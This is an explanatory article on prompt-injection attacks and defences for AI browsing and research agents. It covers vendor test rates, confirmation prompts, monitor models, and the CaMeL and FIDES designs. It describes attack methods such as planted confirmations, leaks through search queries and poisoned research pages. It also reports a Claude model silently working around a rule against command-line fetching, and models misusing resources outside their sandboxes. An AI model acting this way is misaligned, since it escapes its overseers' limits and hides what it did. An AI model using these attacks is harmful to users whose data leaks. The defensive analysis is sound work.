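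Twelve days after Anthropic published these results, Zenity presented its coffee email attack on Claude in Chrome and said the weaknesses remained. Both accounts may be right, because Zenity may have used a different model or left auto mode off. A product can also have a low measured attack success rate and still be open to an attack that its maker didn't test.

Anthropic has since released newer models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

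### Why vendors' rates cannot be ranked

Anthropic reported all of these figures itself. It chose the scenarios, ran the tests and decided which safeguards to include, and other companies make those choices differently. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 was unusual in reporting injection results separately for each setting. A single overall rate from another company could be an average of results from very different settings.

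Even one company's cards are hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a coding environment, yet the rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. The newer model may have been less resistant, or the attacker may have improved between tests. The number of attempts also affects the result. When Opus 4.6 operated a desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

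A shared set of attacks allows a fairer comparison. Gray Swan built such a set with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several model developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, in which attackers try to steal or destroy data, take over a system or spend money. The 1,130 attacks were chosen from a public competition, favouring those that worked on several models.

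On this benchmark, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two GPT-5.6 models tested, Terra and Luna, were less robust, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, rather than 20.0%, so the attacks evidently tended to fail together.

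These numbers still don't rank the products. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included them. This probably didn't favour Claude, but it means the test compared different kinds of system. Contestants had produced the collection of attacks partly by targeting Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic says that model's results aren't directly comparable. The attacks were also fixed, and a developer can make a model resist familiar attacks without making it equally resistant to new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who adapted to a defence got past most of the published defences tested, many of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

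### Asking the user

A confirmation request usually shows the user the proposed action, such as the recipient and text of an email, or the tool name and input for a call to an MCP server. It seldom shows which page or message led the agent to propose the action. A user asked to approve opening a web address therefore has to judge the address without knowing whether the proposal came from their own question or from a stranger's comment.

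In some products, the model decides when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before consequential steps, and in a test of 607 tasks it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. An attacker can also target the model's decision. Zenity did this by planting text that gave Atlas a confirmation in the user's name. Software that pauses before every use of a particular tool avoids this weakness, but it asks far more often.

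Frequent approval requests are a poor fit for deep research. If a run makes 100 searches and a careful user takes ten seconds to check each one, the user would spend about 17 minutes approving searches for a report they delegated to save time. If they stepped away, the run would stop at its first request. Most people would approve everything or look for a setting that turns the requests off.

Anthropic has acknowledged that constant requests tire people and make them pay less attention to what they approve, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). In the company's study of coding agents, few testers refused a dangerous command placed among routine requests, much as a leak might appear in the middle of a long research run. The study didn't measure how people respond to a rare request about an obviously serious action, such as a payment.

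Confirmation prompts are more useful when they are rare and appear just before data crosses a boundary. After reading private files, an agent could show the user a single list of the searches it plans to run next. Comparing that list with the files is easier than judging each query as it appears. However, the user would still have to recognise private details in ordinary wording, and the agent could no longer choose each search based on the results of the previous one.

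### A second model that checks tool calls

In its deep research documentation, OpenAI suggests a monitor for developers whose agent reads sensitive data before it searches the web. The developer's program sends each proposed tool call to a second model, with a prompt describing it as an expert in detecting exfiltration. This model answers "block" or "allow" and gives a reason of three to seven words. Its instructions are to block only attempts to change a model's behaviour, leak hidden context or steal data.

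In the sales example, the monitor would probably detect a search query that ends in an encoded customer record. It would have much less evidence of a leak if the agent searched for payroll software for a company with the customer's number of employees. In OpenAI's example, the monitor receives only the tool call, so it can't identify the number as coming from a private file. It also can't detect the mosaic effect that Gurung and colleagues measured, in which several harmless-looking queries together reveal a fact.

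A developer could give the monitor more information, such as the user's request, earlier queries and private files, so that it could compare a query with the data it might reveal. But if the monitor also received the pages the agent had read, instructions planted in those pages might mislead both models. The narrow input in OpenAI's example limits this risk, though an attacker may still influence the monitor through the wording of the call.

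OpenAI gives no rate of missed leaks or false alarms for this example. But its Operator card reports results for a related monitor, which checked the screen for injected instructions and could pause the agent. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted injections, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

The second figure would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of leaks and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent calls, and one call in 10,000 is a leak. Out of a million calls, 100 would be leaks, and the monitor would block 99 of them. It would also block about 10,000 innocent calls, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A research run with 100 calls would average one false alarm. Sending every alarm to the user would bring back the fatigue the monitor was meant to avoid, and silently blocking searches might leave the report without a useful source.

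Anthropic's auto mode combines a detector for incoming text with a classifier for outgoing actions. Anthropic says that an attack must therefore defeat both independently. But the two may fail together, because an attack disguised as a normal part of the user's task could seem harmless as text and lead to an action that also seems harmless. Anthropic doesn't report the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks in its injection tests, so it is unclear how many were blocked to reach zero in the browser tests.

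### Why a well-behaved model is not an access control

Training can reduce an agent's mistakes, but an agent may still break a rule even when nobody is attacking it. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found a case where the model had clear instructions not to fetch web addresses through the command line. When the approved tool couldn't open a page, the model reasoned that the rule didn't apply, fetched the page with a command-line program and didn't tell the user.

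Attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. They still matter for the design of a research agent, because a provider that checks addresses only in its page-reading tool would have no protection if the agent could also fetch pages by running code.

Anthropic later tested this tendency in an evaluation called Siren, published on 24 November 2026. Researchers gave six Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with useful resources just outside the permitted area. Exame reports that Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products, and the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. Stating the rules explicitly reduced the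 attempts. Anthropic's developer documentation nevertheless says that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises limiting network access to the destinations a task needs.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the text

CaMeL is a design that assumes a model will obey any hostile text it reads. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), who worked at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the price of semaglutide in a supplier's latest email and send it to Maria in finance. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

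1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email from the supplier, extracts a price and sends the price to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and fetches the email.
3. A separate model with no tools reads the email and returns the price in a fixed format, such as a number. The planning model doesn't see the email.
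4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy lets Maria see data from this email, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the model that reads it may be completely misled. But that model can't send anything, and the program has no line that forwards the mailbox. The worst the model can do in this example is return a false price.

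This is close to what Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler. The authority to send a message comes with a record of what the message contains and who may receive it, so the agent doesn't have a general permission to send messages, whose use any text could redirect.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email, online banking and booking travel, and 629 security tests that add planted instructions to those tasks. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version had reported 67% for CaMeL.

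The proof covers only what the interpreter enforces, so the guarantee depends on a sensible policy. If the policy often requires the user's approval, the guarantee also depends on the user paying attention. The researchers acknowledge that information can also leak indirectly, for example when a program visits a website only if a private file contains a certain word.

AgentDojo's tasks also suit the method because most follow a predictable sequence of steps. To pay a bill, for example, the agent finds the bill, reads the amount and makes the payment, whatever the amount is.

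### Later designs

Microsoft's FIDES, which its researchers described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible because the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program at the start. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES among Microsoft's defences. The software keeps untrusted results in variables whose contents are hidden from the model by default. If the model reads a variable, the software labels its context "untrusted" and may refuse any later action that requires trusted input. FIDES also labels data as public or confidential, so it can stop a private record from entering a message to an outsider.

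*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the separation to agents that operate a desktop. These agents normally look at the screen before every click, and the screen may contain hostile text. In the new design, the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different things the screen might show. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of desktop tasks, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. An attacker could no longer add a step to the plan but might still alter the screen to push the agent into a different branch of it.

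### Why open-ended research is a hard case

An agent writing the semaglutide report could plan in advance to search for the drug's costs, read the first 20 results and extract a figure from each, but it couldn't plan a search about a reimbursement dispute that it discovers only by reading those results. Luo and colleagues describe this dependence on earlier reading as the special feature of planning in research agents, which may retrieve pages tens or hundreds of times in one session.

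A developer could let the reading model return a list of follow-up topics. The planning model would then choose its next step based on text that an attacker may have written, so CaMeL's guarantee about the sequence of actions would no longer cover the direction of the research. The developer could limit the damage by letting those topics affect only search queries, so they couldn't add an email or a file transfer to the plan.

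Labels could still protect private data. A query that contains anything from a customer's record inherits the record's label, and the software blocks it from reaching a public search engine. This would stop the leak in the sales example however the attacker worded the page.

Labels that mark data as private spread to later queries. Once a planning model has read a private file, the software can't determine which parts of the model's next query came from the file, so it has to treat that whole query and every later one as private. The agent can then no longer search the web. Separating public and private research, as OpenAI advises, produces the same result more simply. Keeping private values in hidden variables delays the problem, but an agent that can't see a file's contents also can't use them to decide what to look up.

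Such an agent can return to the web only after someone removes the label from its query. A fixed rule could approve queries made from a short list of public terms. In the question about Lee's Market, however, the useful query contains a percentage from an internal file, and no simple rule can determine whether that percentage is harmless. The user or a monitor must then decide, with the weaknesses both already have. Data-flow control makes this decision visible and confines it to one place, which is an improvement over letting an agent mix private files and web searches freely.

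None of these defences keeps false claims out of the agent's report. Luo and colleagues tested several defences against agenda seeding, their attack in which the attacker invents a measure for comparing products. Injection detection failed because the attacker's pages contain no instructions. Anchoring the agent's searches to the user's original question also failed, presumably because the invented measure seems relevant to that question. Prompting the agent to verify what it read lowered the attack's success rate but made the reports clearly less useful.

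Luo and colleagues' own defence, provenance tagging, kept the quality of the research, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait over several sites. This is consistent with *HAE-GEO*, a study they cite, in which fabricated sources that supported one another made agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. Labels based on a site's reputation would also be weak, because an attacker may not need a site of their own. In *WARP*, another study they cite, researchers rewrote about 13 words on a single page of user contributions that agents often retrieved, and 38% to 51% of the reports cited that page.
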